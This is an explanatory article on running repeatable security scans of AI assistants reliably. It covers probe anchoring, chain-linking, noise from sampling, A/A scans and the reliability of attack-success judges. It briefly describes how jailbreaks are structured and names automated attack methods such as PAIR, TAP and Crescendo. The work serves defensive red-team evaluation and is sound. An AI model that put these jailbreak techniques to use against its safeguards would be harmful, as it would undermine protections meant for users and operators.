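Educational testers faced a similar problem decades ago. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a survey of what American students know, required by Congress. Its 1986 reading scores showed a steep drop since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. Oddly, 13-year-olds had improved slightly, according to *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988). The drop delayed publication for months and was apparently the first such abnormal result in NAEP's 18 years, according to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988).

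The Educational Testing Service, which administered the assessment, looked for mistakes, and Beaton and colleagues ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. The remaining possible explanation was the changes the organisation had made to the test itself since 1984, but the existing data were not enough to estimate their effect.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports the findings of a panel of 15 experts appointed by the Education Department. Students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and answered more background questions, which may have hurt the weaker students most. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high. School reforms in 1983 may have caused more students to drop out, raising the average among the 17-year-olds who remained. This would be an exit effect, caused by students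 rather than probes leaving the tested group.

One panelist, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that the decline was real and that the move away from phonics may have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, thought curricula change too slowly to explain so large a drop in two years.

NAEP tested students again in 1988 to check whether the drop was real. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (1990), by Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, gives the full analysis. According to Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, it concluded that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. So Chall was right that reading had declined, though by much less than the raw scores showed. Most of the apparent drop probably arose because the testers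 had put the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. Zwick (1992) attributes part of it to a change in the order of the questions. The 1990 analysis ended with the advice "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP's officials still didn't fully understand the 1986 results and left them out of the trend.

A security scan can go wrong in the same way when the probes stay identical but their context changes. If a scanner sends several probes in one conversation, or the target remembers earlier conversations, an answer may depend on which probes came before it. Adding 20 new probes could then change the results of the old 200. A team can avoid this by starting every attempt in a fresh session with the memory cleared.

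### Anchor probes

After 1986, NAEP split its assessment in two. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a long-term trend assessment that reuses the same questions and procedures, and a main assessment that follows changes in what schools teach. The long-term series is still running, and K-12 Dive compares students' answers from 2025 with those from 1984. Officials declare a "break in trend" when the main assessment changes too much for a fair comparison, as the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) notes they did for science in 2009.

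A security team can do something similar by keeping some probes, called anchors, unchanged from scan to scan. In the invented example, the company could keep 150 of its 200 probes as anchors and gradually replace the other 50. It would plot the anchor results on one line to see whether the assistant has changed, and the newer probes' results on another to see how exposed the assistant is to current attacks. Following Microsoft's advice to run old and new attacks together would produce both lines, as long as nobody pools the results. The two lines may not agree, just as NAEP's don't quite match where they cover the same years, according to its National Assessment Governing Board.

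The anchors should cover everything the full set covers, as Kolen requires of the common questions that link one test to the next. If the company's anchors were all attempts to extract customer data, the anchor line would miss a new weakness to refund fraud. Drawing the anchors at random within each category is safer than picking favourites. They also need a range of difficulty, because a probe that always succeeds can't reveal a further decline in security, and one that never succeeds can't reveal an improvement.

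New probes can join the trend once they have a baseline. The 1990 analysis of the reading test recommended that NAEP use new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Under the same rule, a probe that first appears in this Monday's scan does not affect the trend until next Monday, when the company can compare its two results.

A team can also keep one part of a probe constant while it replaces the rest. Piet and colleagues divide a jailbreak prompt into an exploit, which is the text meant to defeat the model's safeguards, and a payload, which is the harmful request. One of their detection methods takes the exploit from a suspicious prompt, combines it with ten fixed payloads and counts the kinds of harmful answer that result. This method's accuracy stayed constant over the ten months even though the exploits changed. A company could likewise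 keep the same 20 forbidden requests for years and change the exploits around them. The attacker's goals would then stay the same, although the scores would still shift with the strength of the exploits.

### Overlap scans

A team that has to replace most of its probes at once, perhaps because it is changing scanners, can run the old and new sets against the same version of the target, on the same day and with the same judge. Any difference between the two scores, apart from chance, then comes from the probes. NAEP used a similar method when it changed its procedures in the 1980s. It tested "bridge samples" of students under conditions kept close to the earlier ones.

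Suppose the old probes score 12% in the overlap scan and the new ones score 18%. A month later the company runs only the new probes and gets 24%. The old probes would have scored 18% if the new set always scores six points higher, 16% if it always scores one and a half times as high, and 16.4% if the gap is constant in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The overlap scan can't show which rule is right. Subtracting six points fails near zero, since a later score of 5% on the new probes would become −1%, so one of the other two rules is usually the better choice.

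All three rules assume that the relationship between the two sets stays the same after the changeover. Kolen points out that for NAEP, a link measured in one year might not hold in another, and that only repeated overlaps can check whether it does. The danger is greater for a security scan because a single fix can block half the new attacks and leave the old ones untouched. A team with the resources should run both sets for several scans, including at least one after a significant change to the target.

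Chance also affects the link. With 1,000 attempts on each set, the six-point gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points by the simple formula for independent attempts. Any error in the gap shifts every later point on the spliced line in the same direction, so the overlap scan is a good place for extra attempts.

### Chain-linking

Statistical offices have to track prices while shops keep dropping old products and adding new ones. One solution is chain-linking. The office compares prices only for products on sale in both of two neighbouring periods, then multiplies these short comparisons together to make a long series. For a security scan, each link is

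rₜ = (success rate in scan t on the probes it shares with scan t − 1) / (success rate in scan t − 1 on those same probes),

and the chained score after T scans is the starting ASR × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T.

In the earlier example, the success rate on the shared probes fell from 13% to 11%, so the link is 11/13, or 0.85. The chained score falls from 12% to about 10.2%, while the raw ASR rises to 15%. Chain-linking needs no special overlap scan and works even when a few probes are replaced every week.

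A chained score can drift very far from the actual ASR. Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time in their first month, fall to 30% in their second as defenders respond, and then leave the scan. Every month, half the probes are new and half are a month old, so the ASR is always 45%. But the probes shared by two consecutive scans always fall from 60% to 30%, so every link is 0.5. The chained score goes from 45% to 22.5% to 11.3%, and after six months it is 0.7%, even though 45% of the attacks in the scan still succeed.

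Each link in that example is correct, because the target became twice as resistant to each batch of attacks. But no link covers the arrival of new attacks, so the chained result includes every fix but none of the new weaknesses. A team that uses chain-linking should keep its original probes and rerun them about every six months. If the direct comparison with the first scan differs from the chained result, the chain has drifted.

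Random error can build up too. If a team replaces its whole probe set four times and measures each gap independently with a standard error of 1.6 points, the combined standard error is 1.6 × √4, or 3.2 points. That is larger than the rise the company in the example wants to explain.

### Linking by item response theory

Testing organisations often use item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each question separately from the ability of the person answering it. In a security scan, the probes take the place of the questions and the target's vulnerability takes the place of ability. A common form of the model is

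P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(v − b))),

where v is the vulnerability of this version of the target, b is the difficulty of the probe, and a is how sharply the probe distinguishes between stronger and weaker targets. If a = 1 for every probe, this simplifies to

ln(p/(1 − p)) = v − b.

Only the gap between v and b matters, so the team can set v to zero for the first version. Suppose the anchors are equally difficult and succeed 12% of the time against that version, which gives them a difficulty of 1.99. Against the next version they succeed 15% of the time, so v has risen to 0.26. A new probe succeeds 60% of the time against this second version, so its difficulty is −0.15. The team can then calculate that the new probe would have succeeded about 54% of the time against the first version, even though nobody ran it then. Once the new probes have difficulties on the same scale, they can gradually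 replace the anchors.

The calculation assumes that the probes keep their relative difficulty. If the target becomes more vulnerable, all the probes must become easier by the same amount in log-odds (or by an amount proportional to a, when a varies). Kolen describes an exception that Zwick found in NAEP's science assessment. A question about acid rain, asked four times between 1978 and 1988, became easier, presumably because of heavy news coverage. A famous jailbreak can instead become harder, as developers train their models to refuse it while other probes stay equally difficult.

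NAEP's analysts check for such changes and exclude questions whose estimated parameters shift a lot. Kolen warns that this can make it hard to separate a real change in students' ability from a change in how particular questions work. In security, simply excluding probes that shift could be dangerous. If six probes go from never working to always working after an update, they violate the model's assumption, but they are also the most important result in the scan. The team should leave them out of the link and investigate them separately.

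The method also needs more data than most scans produce. The Education Department's plan for NAEP in 1990 called for a national sample of 90,000 students, while a company may have one assistant in a few versions. A single target isn't enough to get a reliable value of a, and a probe with no successes in five attempts has no finite estimate of difficulty. Scanning a range of other models would help, provided the probes that are hard for them are also hard for the company's assistant. For the Monday scan, a simple anchor line is probably better.

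Item response theory may influence which probes a team chooses. Kolen reports that Jones, who wrote a history of NAEP, suspected the theory had affected the assessment's content. After NAEP adopted it, the testers chose fewer extremely easy or difficult questions. A security team that did the same would discard attacks that always work, which it needs to know about, and attacks that never work, which could reveal a later regression.

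### Probes that stay because they worked

Keeping only the probes that succeeded last time saves money, but some of them succeeded partly by luck and will do worse next time even if nobody fixes anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose each of the 200 probes in the Monday scan has a true success rate of 12%. With five attempts each, about 94 probes succeed at least once. Those probes account for all 120 successes in roughly 472 attempts, an observed success rate of 25%. The company keeps only these probes and runs them again the following Monday, when they succeed at their true rate of 12%. The dashboard shows the ASR on "known weaknesses" falling by half, and the company will probably credit the drop to that week's work on the system prompt.

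Real probes differ in strength, which makes the fall smaller but doesn't remove it. If half of them have a true rate of 2% and half have 22%, the average is still 12%. About 81 succeed at least once, and those have an observed rate of 30% but an expected rate of 20% next time. Probes that failed every time change in the opposite direction, so their success rate tends to rise. A team that keeps only those probes to check that old defences still hold will see some successes next week and may mistake them for a regression.

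New attacks often enter a scan after a researcher tries many prompts and adds one that worked to the library. The prompt's success rate in that search is biased upward because it was chosen for succeeding, and a team that uses that rate as the baseline will record an improvement that never happened. The first scan after the prompt is added gives a fair estimate, because the researcher chose the prompt before seeing that scan's results.

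The remedy is to choose the probes with one set of data and measure them with another. After picking the 94 probes, the company can run them again on the unchanged assistant and use the new results as the baseline. If engineers have already changed the assistant, the company can return to the first scan and select probes using only the first two of the five attempts at each. The other three attempts then give an unbiased baseline for the probes it selected.

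To track the long-term trend, the company can use a held-out set of, say, 50 probes drawn at random from the 200 before it sees any results. It keeps them whether they succeed or fail, and engineers don't see them or use them to design fixes. Keeping the set private also protects against leakage. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists private held-out evaluations among the defences against an adversary who can contaminate training or test data. A held-out set becomes less reliable over time, because each time engineers use its score to choose the best version of the assistant, a little information about the probes gets into the design. If the company has to show engineers a held-out probe that exposes a serious weakness, it should move that probe to the open set and draw a replacement at random from a reserve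 set aside at the start.

### Categories and weights

A change in the mix of categories can move the ASR by itself. Suppose the Monday scan has 100 probes aimed at customer data, which succeed 6% of the time, and 100 aimed at improper refunds, which succeed 18% of the time. The overall rate is 12%. The next week the scanner happens to generate 50 data probes and 150 refund probes. The overall rate rises to 15%, although the assistant is as resistant in each category as before.

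The simplest protection is to run the same number of probes from each category in every scan. If the company drew 200 probes at random from a library split evenly between the two categories, the number from each would typically differ from 100 by about seven. That would move the ASR by about 0.4 points, which is small but easy to avoid.

If the numbers do vary, the company can calculate the overall rate with fixed weights:

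ASR = Σ W_c × ASR_c,

where ASR_c is the success rate in category c and the weights W_c add up to 1. With a weight of one half for each category, the second week's score goes back to 12%. Fixed weights also let a company run extra probes in a rare but important category without distorting the total. Kolen notes that the main NAEP assessment samples minority students more heavily so that it can compare groups with reasonable precision. The long-term trend assessment doesn't, and its trends for those students are less precise as a result.

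Choosing the weights is partly a judgement about what matters. Equal weights are easy to explain. Weights based on how often attackers try each kind of attack bring the score closer to the company's actual exposure, if it has good records of attacks. Weights based on harm give more influence to a leak of customer data than to a wrongly promised refund. The choice can reverse the trend. Suppose the ASR for data leaks rises from 6% to 9%, while the ASR for refunds falls from 18% to 14%. With equal weights, the overall ASR falls from 12% to 11.5%. If data leaks have a weight of 80%, it rises from 8.4% to 10%.

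The company should therefore choose its weights before it sees the results, and also plot each category separately. If its priorities change later, it can recalculate the whole series with the new weights, since that requires only the old success rates for each category.

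## Measuring how much scores move when nothing has changed

A company that keeps its probes, categories and weights fixed will still get a slightly different score from each scan. It can measure this variation by running A/A scans, which are repeat scans of the same assistant when nothing is known to have changed. The name comes from A/B testing, in which a website shows two versions of a page to two groups of visitors. In an A/A test both groups see the same version, so any difference between them is noise.

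Noise comes from several places, and more attempts reduce some kinds but not others.

### Random choice of words

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Higher temperature settings make unlikely picks more common. An early pick can decide the outcome, because an answer that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal.

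Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often such picks change the result. Larsen sent 876 openly harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and, at each, five random seeds (the numbers that start the random generator). A judge sorted the 70,080 answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests drew more than one kind of answer. With the temperature held fixed, this share averaged 7.8% across the four models at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Many of the changes were between a refusal and a partial answer, and when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the overall share fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

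The flips were concentrated in a few topics. Of 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers fell into the same class. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. This is consistent with the variance of an attempt with success rate p, which is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a probe that works half the time and 0.02 for one that works 2% of the time. A scan full of probes that work about half the time is therefore noisier than one whose probes nearly always fail.

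Flips in individual probe results partly cancel out in the average. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, reports running the same 60 attacks three times. The overall ASR stayed fairly stable, and 16 of the 30 categories had exactly the same number of successes each time. Exact agreement isn't hard to get, though, with an average of only two attacks per category.

### Different answers at temperature zero

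The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

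The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. On an ordinary machine, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and to save time it splits the additions differently for large and small batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

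Thinking Machines argues that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, a common explanation among engineers for the variation, plays no part when a model is generating answers. Its engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition is the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. A company that rents its model from a provider can't make this change itself.

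The effect varies a lot between models. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked two Claude models 20 harmless questions ten times each at temperature zero. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. In Larsen's experiment, all five answers at temperature zero were identical for 73% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 18% to Qwen 2.5 7B.

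A change of wording usually doesn't change the verdict. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5's answers changed class for only 81 requests (9%). At least 9 of those changes occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical answers.

Scanning at temperature zero gives steadier scores, but if customers use the assistant at 0.7, the scan measures a different system from the one they use.

### New attacks in every scan

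Scanners that write new attacks for each run add more noise. Monteuuis and colleagues studied four attack methods of this general kind. Best-of-N alters a prompt at random until a version works. PAIR and TAP use a model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's answers, and Crescendo works towards the request over several turns. The researchers ran each attack with five seeds against five open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters.

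For most combinations, the highest and lowest scores among the five seeds were at most 20 points apart, but the largest gap was 50 points. It is hard to know how much of this variation came from the attacks, because the test set had ten prompts according to the main text but 1,000 according to an appendix. With ten prompts, one changed result moves the score by ten points. If the true ASR was 80%, five runs of ten independent results would typically spread over nearly 30 points by chance alone.

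Monteuuis and colleagues also had the judge assess each attack up to ten times and counted the attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so it came entirely from randomness in the judge.

### Errors and interrupted runs

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, tested language models as attackers rather than targets. Four models each made 100 runs with the same instructions, trying to break into three services on a deliberately vulnerable server. The results varied widely from run to run. A small Qwen model broke into all three services in 25 runs, two in 36, one in 18 and none in 21, so a single run could have produced any of these results.

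Claude Sonnet 4 broke into all three services in 61 of 100 runs. The other 39 stopped early because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. An early draft of the paper counted these errors as refusals by the model, and Erdem corrected it after going through the logs. The success rate is 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded.

Errors also tend to cluster in time. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) repeated one GPT-4.1 task over five days. Five runs failed on Monday and four on Wednesday, more than on the other days, though the researchers thought this was normal fluctuation. The chart of daily results includes only successful runs, so readers can't use it to see which days had more failures.

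Counting errors as failed attacks makes an assistant look safer when its server is overloaded. A better rule is to resend the attempt after a timeout or an overload error until every probe has its full five answers. Blocks by the company's own filter, however, are part of the defence, so the scan should record them as failed attacks.

### Shifts that affect a whole scan

The sources of noise described so far mostly affect one attempt or one probe at a time. Run-level noise raises or lowers all the scores in a scan together. For example, a provider under heavy load might send requests to a compressed version of its model, which would affect every attempt in a scan run at that time.

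Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such shifts in a fixed version of GPT-4o. From August to October 2025, they gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours and scored the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. Using Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves, they found six statistically significant waves with periods from about nine hours to a week. Together, the waves accounted for 20% of the variance in scores and could move the score by 0.14 from peak to trough.

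This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test compared each of about 88 frequencies with its own 5% threshold, so about four would exceed their thresholds by chance alone. The averages also varied barely more than they would have without any real shifts. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a standard deviation of 0.260/√10, or 0.082. The published figures imply about 0.083 for the actual averages. These data fit a real shift of a point or two on a 100-point scale, but they also fit no shift. The study also covers a single physics problem, so a security team can't use it to estimate how much its own scans will shift.

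Daily scores can look unstable even without run-level noise. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026) ran about 100 everyday tasks on a range of models over two weeks in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72% and swapped places from day to day. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a score near 73% has a standard error of up to four points, so two models one point apart should swap places often even if neither changes. The researchers suggest instead that models may improve and degrade after release. The two DeepSeek models fluctuated most, and they took only 35 of the tests because they can't read images.

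### How to run A/A scans

The company should freeze everything it controls: the assistant's version and settings, the probe text, the scanner and the judge. It should then run the full scan on several different days. Five scans in one afternoon would miss most of the run-level noise because they would share that afternoon's conditions. If the regular scans always run on Monday mornings, some of these A/A scans should too.

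The assistant can change without the company's knowledge. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes 18 months of identical prediction tasks on OpenAI's hosted models. GPT-4o's error rate differed from its average by as much as 43%, which the researchers attribute to a change OpenAI made to the service on 20 November 2024. A change like that partway through the A/A scans would make the noise look much larger than it is, and the company would later dismiss real changes as chance. The company should request a dated model version if the provider offers one, plot the A/A scores in the order the scans ran, and restart the scans if it finds that the model changed.

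### Splitting the variance into three parts

Suppose each scan has M probes with k attempts each, and every attempt scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A simple model for attempt j with probe i in scan t is

score = μ + aᵢ + bₜ + eᵢⱼₜ.

Here μ is the long-run average, aᵢ is how much more or less often probe i succeeds than the average probe, bₜ is the shift that affects the whole of scan t, and eᵢⱼₜ is the luck of the single attempt. The variances of a, e and b are the between-probe variance σ²_B, the within-probe variance σ²_W and the run-level variance σ²_R. For a scan with newly drawn probes, the variance of the ASR is

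Var(ASR) = σ²_B/M + σ²_W/(Mk) + σ²_R.

The company can estimate all three from D A/A scans that use the same probes. Here, p̂ᵢₜ is the success rate of probe i in scan t.

1. Within-probe variance: calculate [k/(k − 1)] × p̂ᵢₜ(1 − p̂ᵢₜ) for every probe in every scan, and take the average.
2. Between-probe variance: calculate each probe's success rate over all the scans, take the variance of these rates across probes, and subtract σ²_W/(kD).
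3. Run-level variance: take the variance of the D overall ASRs, and subtract σ²_W/(Mk).

The subtractions remove the variance that chance in individual attempts would produce anyway. If the last step gives a negative result, the company should treat the run-level variance as zero, meaning that it is too small to detect with these scans.

The method needs at least two attempts per probe. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies a fuller version of the model, with separate terms for judges, to benchmarks scored by a language model. It likewise states that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

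Suppose the company in the invented example runs its Monday scan on five different days without changing the assistant and gets ASRs of 11.8%, 14.4%, 11.1%, 12.6% and 10.1%. The average is 12.0% and the standard deviation is 1.6 points. The first two steps give a within-probe variance of 0.042 and a between-probe variance of 0.063. The five ASRs have a variance of 2.64 squared percentage points, and random variation in single attempts accounts for 0.42 of it. The remaining 2.22 is run-level variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

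| Part | Variance of one attempt | Standard error it adds to a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Between probes | 0.063 | 1.8 points with new probes, 0 with the same probes |
| Within probes | 0.042 | 0.6 points |
| Run level | 0.0002 | 1.5 points |

The run-level variance is tiny for a single attempt, but it matters because averaging over 1,000 attempts shrinks the within-probe variance without reducing the run-level variance.

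### The design effect

The correlation between two attempts with the same probe is

r = σ²_B / (σ²_B + σ²_W),

which is 0.063/0.105, or 0.6, in the example. Leaving run-level noise aside, the variance of the ASR is then

[p(1 − p)/(Mk)] × [1 + (k − 1)r].

The first factor is the usual formula for independent attempts. The second is the design effect, which is how many times larger correlation makes the variance. With five attempts per probe, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 1,000 attempts therefore give only as much precision as 1,000/3.4, or about 294, independent ones, and the standard error is 1.9 points instead of 1.0.

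If r were 1, all five attempts with a probe would give the same result, so the company would have only 200 separate pieces of information. If r were 0, a second attempt with the same probe would provide as much information as an attempt with a new one, so the company would have 1,000 separate pieces.

Adding probes increases the effective sample size more than adding attempts per probe. If the company doubled its attempts to ten per probe, the design effect would rise to 6.4, and the 2,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 312 independent ones. If it instead doubled its probes to 400 and kept five attempts each, the 2,000 attempts would be equivalent to about 588.

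The design effect applies when the 200 probes represent a larger population of attacks, or when the scanner writes new probes each week. When two scans use the same 200 probes, the choice of probes can't cause a difference between them, so the between-probe variance no longer counts. Only the random variation between attempts on the same probe remains, with a standard error of √(0.042/1,000), or about 0.6 points. The usual formula's 1.0 points is therefore too small for a claim about attacks in general and too large for a comparison on fixed probes.

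Adding run-level noise of 1.5 points brings the total to √(1.9² + 1.5²) = 2.4 points for new probes and √(0.6² + 1.5²) = 1.6 points for fixed ones.

### Why more attempts on the same day don't help

Every attempt on a given Monday shares the shift bₜ. If the shift is +1.5 points, the average of 1,000 attempts is too high by 1.5 points, and so is the average of a million. With fixed probes, ten times as many attempts would cut the within-probe error from 0.6 points to 0.2, but the total error would only fall from 1.6 points to 1.5.

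Spreading the same attempts over several days works much better. The company could send each probe once a day for five days instead of five times on Monday. It would still make 1,000 attempts, but the score would average five shifts, which cuts the run-level error to 1.5/√5, or 0.7 points, and the total error to about 0.9 points. Tschisgale and Wulff recommend sampling evenly over a full week, which also averages out any daily or weekly pattern.

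This works only if the shifts on different days are mostly independent. If a provider's slow spell lasts all week, it affects all five days. A weekly average also blurs sudden changes, because a fault that appears on Thursday affects only two of the five days. The company should therefore keep the daily figures as well.

### How many A/A scans are enough

The number of scans limits the estimate of run-level noise, however many attempts each one contains. A standard deviation from five scans is very uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution and S is their observed standard deviation, a 95% interval for the true value runs from

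S√[(D − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅] to S√[(D − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅],

where the χ² values come from the chi-squared distribution with D − 1 degrees of freedom. The table applies this to the example's standard deviation of 1.6 points.

| A/A scans | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 to 10 points |
| 5 | 1.0 to 4.7 points |
| 10 | 1.1 to 3.0 points |
| 20 | 1.2 to 2.4 points |

With five scans, the run-level part alone could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.6 points. A three-point rise would be unusual at the low end of that range and common at the high end. Five scans are enough to catch a serious problem, such as scores that swing by ten points. Ten scans give a usable estimate, and twenty give a fairly good one.

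*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulates a similar problem, in which researchers use only three wordings of a judge's instructions to estimate how much its scores depend on the wording. The method was right on average over 200 simulated studies. But the middle 90% of reliability scores (where the maximum is 1) ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so a single study could have made the same judge look mediocre or nearly perfect.

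A company that can't afford ten A/A scans at once can collect them in pairs. Each week it runs the scan twice, on different days, with no known change in between. If d is the difference between the two ASRs in a pair, the variance of a single scan is approximately

Σd² / (2 × number of pairs).

Ten pairs give about as much information as eleven separate A/A scans, and the assistant can change from one week to the next without distorting the estimate. But scans two days apart miss noise that builds up more slowly. For a trend with one point a week, the two scans in some pairs should be a week apart.

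## Checking the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded

A/A scans keep both the assistant and the judge fixed, so they can't reveal whether the judge makes the same mistakes every time or whether its mistakes will change when the assistant changes.

### Kinds of judge and how they fail

The simplest judge is a list of words or patterns. Some lists contain signs of success, as in garak's profanity detectors. Others contain refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry, I can't", and any answer without one counts as a successful attack. Matching against a list takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it ignores meaning.

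A scanner's judge can easily be wrong about whether an attack succeeded. In an early comparison of scanners, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) checked the judges of four scanners against more than 1,000 answers that they had labelled by hand. In one answer, the target said it was willing to produce unethical content, but the judge in Giskard, one of the scanners, treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded a failed attack. A detector in garak, another of the scanners, missed a jailbreak because the answer began with "ANTI-DAN" without the colon that the detector was written to match. garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37%. These results apply to the versions of late 2024, and the tools have changed a lot since.

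A trained classifier scores each answer and counts the attack as a success if the score is above some threshold, often 0.5. It tends to fail on text unlike its training data. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues mention that the classifier in Huang's jailbreak study counted answers as successes when they contained only a special marker, such as the end-of-text marker. Huang's team had to filter these answers out.

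A language model can also act as the judge, with written instructions on what counts as success. It handles paraphrase much better but can apply its instructions badly. In one of Brokman's examples, the attack asked for two replies to the same question, a normal one and a jailbroken one. The target refused in the first and explained how to hide one's tracks online in the second. The judging model identified the harmful content but still recorded a failed attack, giving the refusal as its reason.

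Human judgment is the usual reference for the other three, but it is slow and expensive, and people disagree when the success criteria are vague. Someone has to write those criteria down before anyone can measure a judge's accuracy.

### Two judges on the same answers

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much a scan's result depends on its judge. They ran 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2 against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times at temperature zero, with up to 100 prompts per category, which produced about 23,000 answers. They scored every answer once with garak's default judges, which are mostly word and pattern lists, and once with Grok-4.1, a language model from xAI.

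The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category. Verdicts decided by coin toss would differ about half the time, so 97% suggests that the judges were using nearly opposite definitions of success.

Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, so Erez and colleagues had a third model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the other verdicts. garak's judges agreed with its labels 72% of the time, and Grok agreed 89% of the time. The gain came from replacing garak's judges with Grok, and the verification step only measured it. The paper nevertheless credits its framework with raising accuracy from 72% to 89%.

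The reference labels came from another language model, which may make some of the same mistakes as Grok. The paper's first author checked them by labelling 200 answers by hand, and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% (Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That is good enough to support the main finding, because even if GPT-5.2 was wrong 7% of the time and every error favoured Grok, Grok would still be ahead, by 82% to 79%.

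The human check is much weaker evidence about individual categories, since 200 answers over 25 categories is an average of eight each. Only one person did the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. GPT-5.2, the most trusted judge in the study, wrongly counted 10 failures as successes and missed only 4 successes, which raises the ASR on those 200 answers by three points. That is as large as the increase the company in the invented example wants to explain.

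The paper's other headline figure, that scores can vary by up to 33 points either way depending on the judge, is a worst case and not an observed range. For each category, the researchers took the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and drew it as a margin on both sides of Grok's ASR. If two judges disagree on 33% of answers, their ASRs differ by 33 points only if every disagreement goes in the same direction. Usually some cancel out. (The paper's table gives Grok an accuracy of 59.5% in a category called Topic, which by the same method would make the margin about 40 points.)

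More accurate judging cost little. Switching to Grok in the few categories with the most to gain raised overall accuracy to 81.9% for an extra 15 cents per scan, and switching in every category raised it to 89.3% for $5.25. Grok did worse than garak's own judges in 4 of the 22 categories, including Leak Replay, where it scored 79% against their 88%. A team can therefore reasonably use a different judge for each category, as long as it keeps the same choices for the whole series of scans.

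### False alarms add up over many attempts

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, with no jailbreak added. They counted a request as successful if the judge marked at least one of its 100 answers as a success. The success rate was 100% when the judge was a list of refusal phrases, 80% when it was a trained classifier, and 50% when it was Qwen3-30B, a language model that followed published scoring instructions.

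The 100% means only that every request got at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, and some of those answers were incoherent. A person who read the answers put the rate at about 42% but used no written criteria. Nobody has validated the Qwen3 judge for this task. The lower figures are more believable, but none of them is reliable enough to use as a reference.

Part of the gap comes from counting a request as broken after a single success, because false successes add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 39% in 50 attempts and 63% in 100. In the Monday scan, with five attempts per probe, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of failures would report at least one success on 23% of the probes that never work. A team that plots ASR@K therefore needs a much more accurate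 judge than one that plots the rate per attempt.

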